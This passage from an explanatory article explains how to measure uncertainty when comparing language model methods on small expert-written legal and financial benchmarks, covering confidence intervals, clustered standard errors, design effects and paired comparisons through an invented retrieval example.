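# Small test sets and the reliability of accuracy comparisons between language model methods, with legal and financial examples

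## Why expert-written question sets are small, and what they are used to decide

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers compare language models (programs, such as ChatGPT, that take in text and write text back) by running them on the same benchmark. They usually measure accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly. In law and finance, practising lawyers and financial analysts write many of these sets, and most contain roughly fifty to a thousand questions. People use the scores to choose a model, the wording of its instructions, or the search method that finds documents for it. The candidates' scores often differ by only a few percentage points, and one can calculate whether a few hundred questions are enough to tell the candidates apart.

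Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, with no partial credit. On a multiple-choice exam, a script compares letters. For free-text answers, somebody has to write a rubric, a list of points that a correct answer must contain. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 413 questions on US law, counts an answer as right only if it meets every point of its rubric and every authority it cites checks out. The best model scored 42.9% by that rule, although it earned 85.4% of the available rubric weight. The method of averaging can also change the ranking. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) gives both the plain share of right answers and an average in which each category of question weighs the same, and the top two models swap places between the two measures.

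### Prompting methods and retrieval methods

A prompting method is a way of wording the text given to a model, without changing the model itself. The prompt may give instructions ("answer only from the attached filing"), include a few example questions with their correct answers (few-shot prompting), or tell the model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) built the prototype of LegalBench, a collection of short legal tasks, partly to find out which of these methods work for law. Most of their tasks come with five labelled examples to put in the prompt, and they found that chain-of-thought prompts raised performance substantially.

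A retrieval method selects the documents a language model reads. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages and the model answers from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam. The simplest search matches keywords. BM25, a common formula for this, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search converts the question and each passage into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A reranker is a second model that reorders the short list from the first search, usually more slowly and thoroughly. Real pipelines chain these steps. In one pipeline that *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested on financial exam questions, BM25 fetches 30 candidate formulas, a graph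 of related formulas expands the pool to at most 80, and a reranker keeps ten.

A single study can involve many such choices. In *FINANCEBENCH*, Islam, Kannappan and colleagues tested models on FinanceBench, a set of questions about the public filings of US companies. They gave the models no documents, the correct page, a search index for each filing, one shared index over all the filings, or the whole filing in the prompt. Combining some of these set-ups with four models and two prompt orders gave 16 configurations, all tested on the same 150 questions.

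In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tested each of three embedding models with each of two language models on 100 questions about the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. They work for Isaacus, which makes the embedding model that ranked first. The average gap between the two language models was under two points, or fewer than two questions out of 100.

### Validation sets and test sets

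Anyone who compares methods does two separate things with questions: they choose a method, and then they report how good it is. A validation set is the set of questions they use to choose between prompts, pipelines or settings. A test set consists of questions that they keep out of every choice and use only to report the result, and these also go by the name of held-out questions. (Classical machine learning has a training set as well, from which the model learns its parameters. Prompting mostly does without one, apart from the handful of worked examples.)

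Validation questions are kept separate from held-out ones because a method can score best on the validation set by suiting those particular questions, and only new questions will reveal this. A validation set can also be too small to show any difference between methods. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions of a prompt each got 16 of 24 validation examples right, but their accuracy differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out examples.

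Papers often blur the distinction between validation and test sets. Sometimes only the vocabulary differs, since some writers call the test set a "validation set" and others call the questions used for tuning a "dev set". In other cases, the validation questions are used as the test. GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, has a private test set, so *VeRO* (2026), a study of software that tunes AI agents automatically, uses GAIA's 87 validation questions as its held-out set because "the community evaluates on validation". If the rest of the community also tunes on those questions, no score on them is strictly a test score. In retrieval research, *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) points out that the BEIR and BRIGHT collections do not provide a development set for each task, which leaves researchers without proper data for tuning their methods.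 *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), a survey of 17 agent benchmarks, found that many lacked adequate held-out questions and had no stated plan to add them.

Both Vals AI benchmarks mentioned so far have separate validation and test questions. Bigeard and colleagues divide their 537 questions into 200 for validation and 337 for test, and Drozdov and colleagues set aside 5 as a public sample, 200 for validation and 208 for test. The main results in both papers pool all the questions. Pooling does no harm if nobody has tuned on the validation questions, and Bigeard and colleagues note that none of their questions were public when they ran the models. But a later team that tunes on the validation questions can report results on only the 337 or 208 test questions, far fewer than the full set.

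*XFinBench* (2025) has enough finance questions for separate development and test sets, with 1,000 in the first and 3,235 in the second. Few expert-written sets are large enough to be split this way. *Bad Genius* (2026) divided FinanceBench's 150 public questions among the stages of an automatic tuning procedure, in sets of 30, 30, 15, 15, 15 and 45. The last set, used for the final evaluation, contains 15 questions of each type.

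### Where the hours go

Expert-written question sets are small mainly because each question requires several stages of expert work. For each question in Legal Research Bench, a practising attorney invented a new set of facts (so that models could not have memorised the case), wrote a reference answer averaging 536 words, listed about six sources, and drew up a rubric of about nine points. A second attorney then reviewed all of this. Drozdov and colleagues estimate that each question took roughly four attorney-hours. The 413 questions therefore took about 1,650 hours, most of a working year for one lawyer.

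Other legal projects report similar or somewhat lower expert time per item. The 39 legal experts behind *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, needed three hours per item on average. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) budgets 125 to 250 expert hours for 250 prompts, or 30 to 60 minutes each, but it deliberately picks compact topics such as appeal deadlines and benefit thresholds.

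Records from finance suggest that skipping the review to save time would be a mistake. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) had 52 finance professionals write 928 questions for *BIGFINANCEBENCH* between September 2025 and March 2026, and had 12 others check them. The checkers made substantive comments or edits on 81% of the items. Islam and colleagues recruited 20 annotators for FinanceBench, but five left early over quality problems and the team discarded their work.

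Grading also takes work, which grows with the number of questions multiplied by the number of methods. To measure how often commercial legal research tools make things up, Magesh and colleagues pasted each of 202 queries by hand into three products, sent the same queries to GPT-4, and had people with legal training score the roughly 800 answers, a process they call "expensive and time-consuming". FinanceBench has 10,231 questions, but its makers drew only 150 for the evaluation because experts were to check every answer from all 16 configurations. That meant reading 2,400 answers, compared with more than 160,000 for the full set.

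Language models now do much of the grading, as in Legal Research Bench, Finance Agent Benchmark and BigFinanceBench, so grading costs less than it used to. Experts must still be paid to write and review the questions.

Some sets are small by design. Guha and colleagues wanted lawyers with no technical background to contribute to LegalBench, so they kept each task small enough for one legal professional to build "in a matter of hours". They invited contributions of as few as 50 to 100 labelled samples. Their 32 contract tasks, adapted from the annotated collection CUAD, have 95 test questions each, and Rule QA, which tests whether a model can state a legal rule or say where to find it, has 50. A year later, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) published the full benchmark in *LEGALBENCH*, with 162 tasks from 36 sources. They reasoned that few-shot prompting needs only a few labelled examples,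 so the effort that once went into large training sets could go into new tasks instead. Small tasks are a sensible use of scarce lawyers for charting which kinds of legal reasoning a model can do at all, but a poor one for telling two prompts apart on any one task.

The table lists the sets by size. Its last column shows how many percentage points accuracy rises when one answer changes from wrong to right.

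| Question set | Built by | Where the questions come from | Questions | One question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench prototype, Rule QA | Guha and colleagues | the research team | 50 | 2.00 |
| LegalBench prototype, one CUAD task | Guha and colleagues | annotated contracts | 95 | 1.05 |
| Legal RAG Bench | Butler and Butler | subject experts | 100 | 1.00 |
| FinanceBench, public part | Islam and colleagues | analysts, partly through templates | 150 | 0.67 |
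| Stanford study of legal research tools | Magesh and colleagues | mostly the research team | 202 | 0.50 |
| Legal Research Bench | Drozdov and colleagues | 15 attorneys | 413 | 0.24 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | Bigeard and colleagues | finance professionals | 537 | 0.19 |
| BigFinanceBench | Wang and colleagues | 52 finance professionals | 928 | 0.11 |
| FinExam-10K | Lin and colleagues | existing exam-preparation material | 10,198 | 0.01 |

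FinExam-10K is more than ten times the size of anything else in the table because its questions already existed. Lin and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions from preparation material for two professional finance qualifications, the CFA and the FRM, and a team of four checked and corrected them. A script can mark the answers. With 5,088 of the questions held out, Lin and colleagues can report a difference of 0.4 points between two methods, which would be less than one question on FinanceBench. However, about a quarter of the collected questions had lost a table, image or passage that the answer depends on, and many questions in legal and financial work do not fit into three or four options.

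### Smaller still, once split by type

Most papers also split the test set by type of question to show where a method does well. The 202 queries in the Stanford study comprise 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 of simple factual recall and 22 with a false premise. Seven of the nine categories in Finance Agent Benchmark have between 29 and 83 questions. In Legal Research Bench, immigration law has 22 questions and family law has 45. A claim that a method is better "on family law" or "on trend questions" therefore usually rests on 20 to 80 questions, and in a group of 22, one answer changes accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points.

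Some subgroups are even smaller. *FinInteract* (2026), which describes its own set of 173 ambiguous financial questions as small, has 94 in one category, 63 in another and only 9 in a third. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) breaks down its results on FinanceBench's 150 questions by type of document, since annual and quarterly reports differ in length and layout. But by the count in *Bad Genius*, those questions draw on 64 annual reports and only 8 quarterly ones. Even with 500 questions, *FinRetrieval* (2026) lists limited statistical power for fine-grained subgroups among its limitations.

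### An invented comparison

The following case is invented, but its numbers are typical of the studies above. A firm wants a system that answers questions about its documents, and its experts have written 150 questions with reference answers. Method A is plain retrieval, in which a search step finds passages and the model answers from them. Method B uses the same search and model but adds a reranker between them, which costs more and slows every answer.

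| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (plain retrieval) | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Method B (retrieval with reranking) | 99 | 51 | 66% |

B is clearly ahead on these 150 questions, by 9 questions or 6 percentage points. But the firm already has the answers to these questions, and it would pay for the reranker only to help with questions its staff have yet to ask. Its experts could just as well have written a different 150, so the firm needs to know whether B would also be more accurate on questions outside this set.

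## Uncertainty from which questions were written

If the firm's experts had written a different 150 questions, method A's score of 60% would probably have been a few points higher or lower, because some sets contain more questions that suit the method than others do. This variation is called question-sampling noise. Its typical size can be calculated from the score and the number of questions if the questions are independent, but the noise is usually larger if several questions share a source.

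### A benchmark as a sample

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a "super-population", an infinite and unseen collection of questions that could have been included. A method's "true accuracy" is the share of this population that it would answer correctly. For the firm, the population is every question its staff might ask about its documents, and 60% is an estimate of A's accuracy on all of them.

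The size of the error follows in a few steps. Write p for the true accuracy. A randomly chosen question scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average score is p. Its variance (the average squared distance from that average) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent questions add up, so the number of right answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and its true value, is the square root:

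standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true p is unknown, so people use the measured accuracy instead. For method A, this gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, and about 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Intervals built this way should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The table gives the figures for a score of 60%.

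| Questions | Standard error (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 46% to 74% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 50% to 70% |
| 150 | 4.0 | 52% to 68% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 56% to 64% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 57% to 63% |

It may be easier to think in whole questions. If A's true accuracy is 60%, it would get between 78 and 102 questions right on roughly 95% of the sets of 150 that the experts might have written. On about 8% of them it would get 99 or more, which is method B's score. (This does not settle whether B is better. Both methods answered the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison is usually more precise than two separate intervals.)

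Because the standard error varies inversely with the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many. For a set of 150, that means writing 450 more, which would take about 1,800 attorney-hours at the four per question that Drozdov and colleagues estimated for Legal Research Bench. The standard error depends much less on the score than on the number of questions. With 150 questions, it peaks at 4.1 points when accuracy is 50% and falls to 2.4 points at 90%.

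The formula above applies only to answers scored as right or wrong. Where a rubric gives partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of n. Miller points out that Meta's technical report on Llama 3 used the right-or-wrong formula for fractional scores too, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

### Where the usual interval breaks down

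If a system gets 27 of 30 questions right, its measured accuracy is 90%, the standard error is 5.5 points, and the usual interval runs from 79.3% to 100.7%, which is above the maximum possible accuracy at its upper end. The problem is worse with a perfect score, because the formula gives a standard error of zero. A model that answered all 22 immigration questions in Legal Research Bench correctly would get an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 22 questions are too few to show that it is always right.

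Both faults come from putting the measured accuracy in place of the true one. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It takes each possible true accuracy in turn, works out the standard error that a system with *that* accuracy would have, and keeps the value if the measured score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Take a true accuracy of 76%. On 30 questions its standard error would be 7.8 points, so a score of 90% is 1.8 standard errors away and 76% stays in. The usual method uses 5.5 points and throws it out. A true accuracy of 98% would have a standard error of only 2.6 points, which puts 90% more than three standard errors away, so the Wilson method rejects a value that the usual method keeps. Solving for the two boundary values gives, with z = 1.96 and p now standing for the measured accuracy:

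( p + z²/2n ± (z/2n) × √( 4np(1 − p) + z² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 27 out of 30 this gives about 74% to 97%. For the perfect score on 22 questions it gives 85% to 100%.

Another common alternative, the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the exact probability of each possible number of right answers instead of the bell curve. It includes every true accuracy at which 27 or more right answers and 27 or fewer right answers each have at least a 2.5% chance. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but the interval is often wider than necessary.

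The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which accuracies are plausible before anyone sees the data. The simplest prior makes every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. After S right answers out of n, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, given the prior.

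| Method | 27 of 30 right | 90 of 150 right (method A) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (central limit theorem) | 79.3% to 100.7% | 52.2% to 67.8% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 52.0% to 67.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 73.5% to 97.9% | not needed here |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 74.2% to 96.4% | not needed here |

An interval that misses the true accuracy without looking odd is a more serious problem than one with an impossible upper limit, which is easy to spot. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often this happens by simulation, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 sets in all, and repeated the whole exercise five times. Then they counted how often each kind of interval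 contained the true accuracy.

With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Coverage was even further from 95% with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the observed answers thousands of times, also had coverage below 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% even on small test sets.

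The 92.5% calls for caution for two reasons. First, the simulated accuracies are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a fifth of them lie below 10% or above 90%, where the usual interval performs worst. It performs better on a benchmark where systems score 60%, as the near-identical intervals for method A show. Second, the simulation draws its accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, which favors that method. When Bowyer and colleagues reran the experiments with accuracies that did not match the prior, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered the true value at least as often as the usual ones, and in many cases more often when the test sets were small.

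Miller recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, provided there is "a large number of questions". Bowyer and colleagues accept that the theorem works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they name no cutoff below which it fails, because that depends on the case. The disagreement is about sets of tens or hundreds of questions, which include nearly all the expert-written sets in law and finance. For these sets, Bowyer and colleagues have the stronger argument, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code and works just as well on large sets.

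The choice of interval makes little difference for an overall score near 60% on 150 questions, but it matters for systems that get nearly everything right and for results split by question type, where a category may have only 20 or 30 questions. Neither simple interval accounts for dependence between questions, which is often the larger problem in legal and financial test sets.

### Questions that share a source

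A cluster is a group of questions that share a source, such as one filing, company or statute, so a system tends to get them right or wrong together. If the software that converts a company's annual report to text garbles the cash-flow table, the system may miss every question that depends on that table. Five questions about that table are therefore closer to one independent observation than to five.

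Miller adjusts for this with the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences. Take the deviation of each question's score from the average score. For each pair of different questions in the same cluster, multiply the two deviations. Add up these products over all clusters, counting each pair in both orders, and divide by n². Adding the result to the square of the simple standard error gives the square of the clustered one:

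clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1/n²) × (sum of the products for all pairs within clusters)

At 60% accuracy, a right answer deviates from the mean by +0.4 and a wrong one by −0.6. Two right answers in a cluster contribute the product of their deviations, +0.16, while two wrong answers contribute +0.36 and one of each contributes −0.24. If the questions are independent, these contributions cancel out on average and the simple formula holds. If answers in a cluster are mostly right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. If all answers in a cluster are the same, each cluster counts as a single observation.

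Miller computed both versions for Anthropic's models on three public benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions about each passage. MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, so each cluster is one problem in all ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
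| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

An error bar on DROP that ignores the passages is about a third of its proper width. On RACE-H the passages hardly matter. The difference depends on how many questions each cluster holds and how strongly they agree, and the two combine in a formula from survey sampling, the design effect:

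design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of questions per cluster, and r is the correlation between the correctness of two answers in the same cluster, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, and the standard error by the square root of the design effect. The effective number of questions is the actual number divided by the design effect, and is how many independent questions would give the same precision.

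Applying the formula in reverse to Miller's ratios, and assuming clusters of equal size, gives correlations of about 0.5 on DROP, 0.3 on MGSM and 0.1 on RACE-H. DROP's 9,622 questions then give roughly as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation directly on two other benchmarks and found a still wider range. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of each school maths problem by changing names and numbers, and the correlation between variants of the same problem was 0.74. SWE-bench Verified contains programming tasks from 12 software projects, and the correlation between tasks from the same project was typically only 0.037. Even a correlation that low matters when many questions share a source. With 50 questions per source, it produces a design effect of 2.8.

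### Effective questions in FinanceBench

The 150 public questions of FinanceBench cite 84 filings from 32 companies, according to *Bad Genius*, which is about 4.7 questions per company. No source here reports the correlation r between questions about the same company, so it has to be assumed. If r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3.7 × 0.2 = 1.74, and the 150 questions measure accuracy about as precisely as 86 independent questions would.

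| Assumed correlation within a company | Design effect | Effective questions | Standard error at 60% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 150 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 127 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 110 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.74 | 86 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.84 | 53 | 6.7 |

Whether a correlation of r = 0.2 is plausible depends on how much a system's accuracy varies between companies. This variation has a standard deviation of √( r × p(1 − p) ). At 60% accuracy, r = 0.2 gives a standard deviation of 22 points, so the system would do very well on some companies and fail most questions about others. A correlation of 0.05 gives about 11 points. Either value is possible for filings that differ in layout and length. Anyone with the question-by-question results can compute the clustered standard error without guessing r.

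The table also assumes that every company has the same number of questions, and unequal numbers increase the design effect. It groups questions only by company, but FinanceBench has other groupings. Fifty of its public questions, a third of the total, each apply one of 25 generic analyst questions, such as whether a company pays a dividend, to a particular company. Each generic question appears twice on average, so a system that misreads one may fail for two different companies.

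Published intervals for FinanceBench do not always account for correlation between questions about the same company. *Bad Genius* reports that an unmodified agent scored 73.2% on the 150 questions, with an interval from 66.9% to 79.3% calculated by resampling individual questions. If the correlation within a company were 0.2, the interval would widen to roughly 65% to 81%. *FinGREAT* (2026), another financial benchmark, uses a safer method. It draws 2,000 bootstrap samples of whole filings, keeping every passage from each filing, so the interval reflects chance variation in which filings are in the set.

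Resampling whole sources works only if there are enough of them. Qiu drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic and varied how many templates they came from. The standard deviation of scores across sets was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10. The simple intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they covered the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised that to 85%, and coverage reached 93% with 20 templates and 97% with 50. FinanceBench has 32 companies, so if they behave like Qiu's templates, a clustered interval should be only slightly too narrow. For a test set built on five or six filings, it would be much too narrow. In Qiu's most extreme case, 40 programming tasks from a single project, the resampled interval never covered the true score, because differences between sources can't be estimated from a single source.

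For such sets, Qiu estimates the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and widens the simple interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% on the sets drawn from few sources.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian Beta-Binomial model, in which each cluster has its own accuracy and a parameter controls how much these accuracies vary around the overall one. A computer draws thousands of candidate pairs of overall accuracy and spread, weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of right answers in every cluster, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies as the interval. In their simulations, only this method had correct coverage at every test-set size, and Miller's clustered standard error gave too little coverage on small sets. But the simulated clustering was severe,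 since their model's definition implies that half of the simulated benchmarks had a within-cluster correlation above 0.59, which is higher than Miller's data imply for any of his three benchmarks. The clustered standard error probably does better on a set like RACE-H than it did in these simulations.

Question writers would do better to use more sources, but this costs more. FinanceBench's documents average 143 pages according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), so an analyst who has worked through one can write more questions about it at a much lower cost than a first question about another. Those extra questions may add little. With the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found, going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

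### When one question becomes five

Housing Statute QA shows how a benchmark's format can create clustering. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) built it from a database of eviction law in more than 50 US jurisdictions, which legally trained researchers and students had filled by looking up the answers in each jurisdiction's statutes. The database contained yes/no questions, free-text questions and multiple-choice questions that could have several right answers. Zheng and colleagues wanted only yes/no questions because a script can grade them reliably. They kept the existing ones and turned each multiple-choice option into a separate yes/no question, so an item with five options became five questions.

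The resulting set has 6,853 questions, far more than other expert-written legal sets. At 60% accuracy, the simple standard error would be 0.6 points. But the five questions from one item concern the same point of law in the same state and rest on the same research, so if the search step fails to find the statute, the model has to guess at all five. As a rough upper case, if every question belonged to such a group of five and the correlation within a group were 0.5, the design effect would be 3. The set would then be worth about 2,300 independent questions, and the standard error would be 1.0 point, which is still precise by the standards of this field. Under the same assumptions, converting 30 multiple-choice items this way would produce 150 questions with the precision of 50 independent ones.

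However, grouping by question type adds no noise if the designers fix the mix of types in advance, because differences between the types then cannot cause variation from one set to the next. Suppose the firm's 150 questions consist of 50 lookups of a single figure, 50 comparisons and 50 questions of judgement, and method A gets 40, 30 and 20 of them right. Any replacement set would have the same 50-50-50 split, so only variation within each type counts, and the standard error falls slightly, from 4.0 to 3.8 points. Qiu shows that this situation is easy to mistake for clustering that does add noise. In MATH-500, a set of competition problems, grouping by subject and difficulty gives a correlation of 0.40, which looks like strong clustering. But when Qiu drew sets with a fixed mix of subjects and difficulty levels, simple intervals covered the true score 99% of the time.

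### When only these questions matter

A fundamental objection is that these comparisons have no sampling error, because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions and nobody draws anything at random. Every system answers the same 150 questions, and method B got nine more right than method A.

The objection is correct if the 150 questions are all that anyone cares about. For example, a buyer's lawyers might have to check 150 contracts for a change-of-control clause before an acquisition closes, and afterwards they know the right answer for every contract. If A was right on 90 and B on 99, B did better on this job, and no confidence interval is needed. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) makes this point about medical literature reviews, where a language model sorts abstracts into relevant and irrelevant. If researchers know the correct label of every abstract in a review, they have the complete population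 rather than a sample, so an interval makes sense only if they say which wider population it is about.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares intervals for both on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions happen to be in the set. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The simple standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, where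 the only uncertainty is that a model may answer the same question differently on another run.

Either quantity can be the right one to use, depending on what people do with the score. The firm in the invented example is choosing a system for future questions, so it needs generalized accuracy. Almost every published claim that one retrieval method is better than another for legal or financial work is also about generalized accuracy. Someone ranking systems on FinanceBench alone can leave out sampling error, but needs to include it to claim that the winner is better at reading company filings.

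Sometimes the test questions are a sizable share of a finite population. Suppose the buyer's lawyers have 600 contracts and have checked method A on a random 150 to decide whether to trust it with the rest. They already know its accuracy on that quarter, so only the other three quarters are uncertain. Survey statisticians account for this by multiplying the variance by the unseen share, here 0.75, which reduces the standard error for accuracy on all 600 from 4.0 to 3.5 percentage points. The correction is negligible when the sample is a tiny part of the population.

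The same reasoning applies to clusters. Housing Statute QA covers practically all US jurisdictions, so someone interested in US housing law need not worry about which states were included. FinanceBench covers 32 companies out of thousands, so an analyst should include the uncertainty from which companies were chosen unless they follow only those 32.

### Expert questions are not a random sample

One could also accept that the wider population matters but object that the benchmark is not a random sample from it. Lawyers and analysts write questions that they find interesting, can answer with confidence, and can grade, and they have no list of all possible questions to draw from. In that case, the formulas assume random sampling that did not take place.

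*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a review of language model benchmarks, covering 445 articles according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The review found that 27.0% of the benchmarks relied on convenience sampling, meaning that their makers used material already at hand, and that only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling for any part. One of the review's examples is a maths exam taken without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark made from old papers gives little evidence of performance on problems with awkward numbers. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in their legal sets may not reflect the full natural distribution of legal questions, and that bar exam questions in particular rest on short, stylised, fictional facts.

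The resulting errors can be larger than the sampling noise. In the firm's test, the experts chose an even split of 50 lookups, 50 comparisons and 50 questions of judgement, on which method A scored 80%, 60% and 40%, or 60% overall. If only 10% of the staff's questions in daily use are lookups, 30% are comparisons and 60% call for judgement, A's accuracy in use would be 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 50%. That is 10 points below the measured score and just outside its confidence interval of 52% to 68%. Writing 1,500 questions with the same even split would shrink the interval to about 58% to 62%, but it would still be centred on 60%.

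If the firm knows the real mix, it can correct this error by weighting the three scores accordingly, as in the sum above. Weighting raises the standard error somewhat, to 4.7 points, because the result now depends heavily on the 50 questions of judgement. It cannot correct for types of question that the experts never wrote. If staff often ask about scanned letters and the set contains no such questions, the scores don't measure accuracy on them.

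The intervals still show how much the score would vary if the same people wrote another set in the same way, which is the least uncertainty that a claim about new questions can have. If this variation alone could easily produce the gap between two methods, the possibility of a skewed question mix does not make the gap more credible. A gap clearly larger than this variation still needs a separate argument that the questions resemble the intended use. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers who use convenience samples to discuss how far their conclusions generalise, which they have to judge from knowledge of the field because no formula can determine it.

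A firm testing a system for its own use can often do better than a public benchmark. If staff already send their questions to a search tool or a help desk, the firm can draw 150 at random from the log and pay experts to write the reference answers and grade the system's output, without having them choose the questions. The questions are then a random sample of past use, and the confidence interval applies to the system's accuracy on the questions staff ask, at least until those questions change. *Measuring what Matters* argues that smaller sets with good sampling can be more valid than larger ones without it.

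## Comparing two methods on the same questions

On the firm's 150 questions, method A's 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 68% and method B's from 58% to 74%. The test may still be able to separate the two methods even though these intervals overlap. Each interval shows how far one score may lie from its own true value, but the firm needs to know how far the measured gap of 6 points may lie from the true gap. That error is usually smaller than the two intervals suggest.

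Suppose first that A and B had each answered a different random set of 150 questions. Their errors would be independent, so their variances would add up:

unpaired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

Standard errors of 4.0 points for A and 3.9 for B give a standard error of 5.6 points for the gap, and the gap's 95% interval runs from −4.9 to +16.9. A gap of about 11 points would exclude zero, but the separate intervals for A and B overlap until the gap reaches about 15. Requiring no overlap is too strict because independent errors rarely push one score far down and the other far up at the same time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists reading overlapping error bars by eye as a common practice that does not show whether the best-scoring system is really best.

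### Why shared questions make the gap more precise

A and B answered the same 150 questions, which also makes the comparison more reliable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may simply have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. In the firm's test, both methods will probably get a question about a badly scanned table wrong. If the experts had written more such questions, both scores would have been lower, but the gap would have changed little.

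A paired comparison uses this by comparing the methods question by question. It needs a table of how often they were right together:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| A wrong | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| Total | 99 | 51 | 150 |

The two methods are both right or both wrong on 117 questions. On the other 33, called discordant questions, only one method is right. B is right on 21 of these and A on 12.

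Miller gives the standard error of the gap in terms of the correlation between the two methods' scores, which is high if they tend to get the same questions right:

paired standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B )

If the correlation is zero, this is the unpaired formula. In the invented example the correlation is 0.53, which lowers the standard error from 5.6 points to 3.8 and makes the 95% interval for the gap about −1.4 to +13.4 points. A negative correlation would make the standard error larger than the unpaired one, but negative correlations are rare in practice. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks.

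One can get the same result from the discordant questions alone. Subtract A's score from B's on each question, which gives +1 on 21 questions, −1 on 12 and 0 on the rest. With b for the questions that only B got right and c for those that only A got right, the standard error of the average difference is

paired standard error = √( ( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / n )

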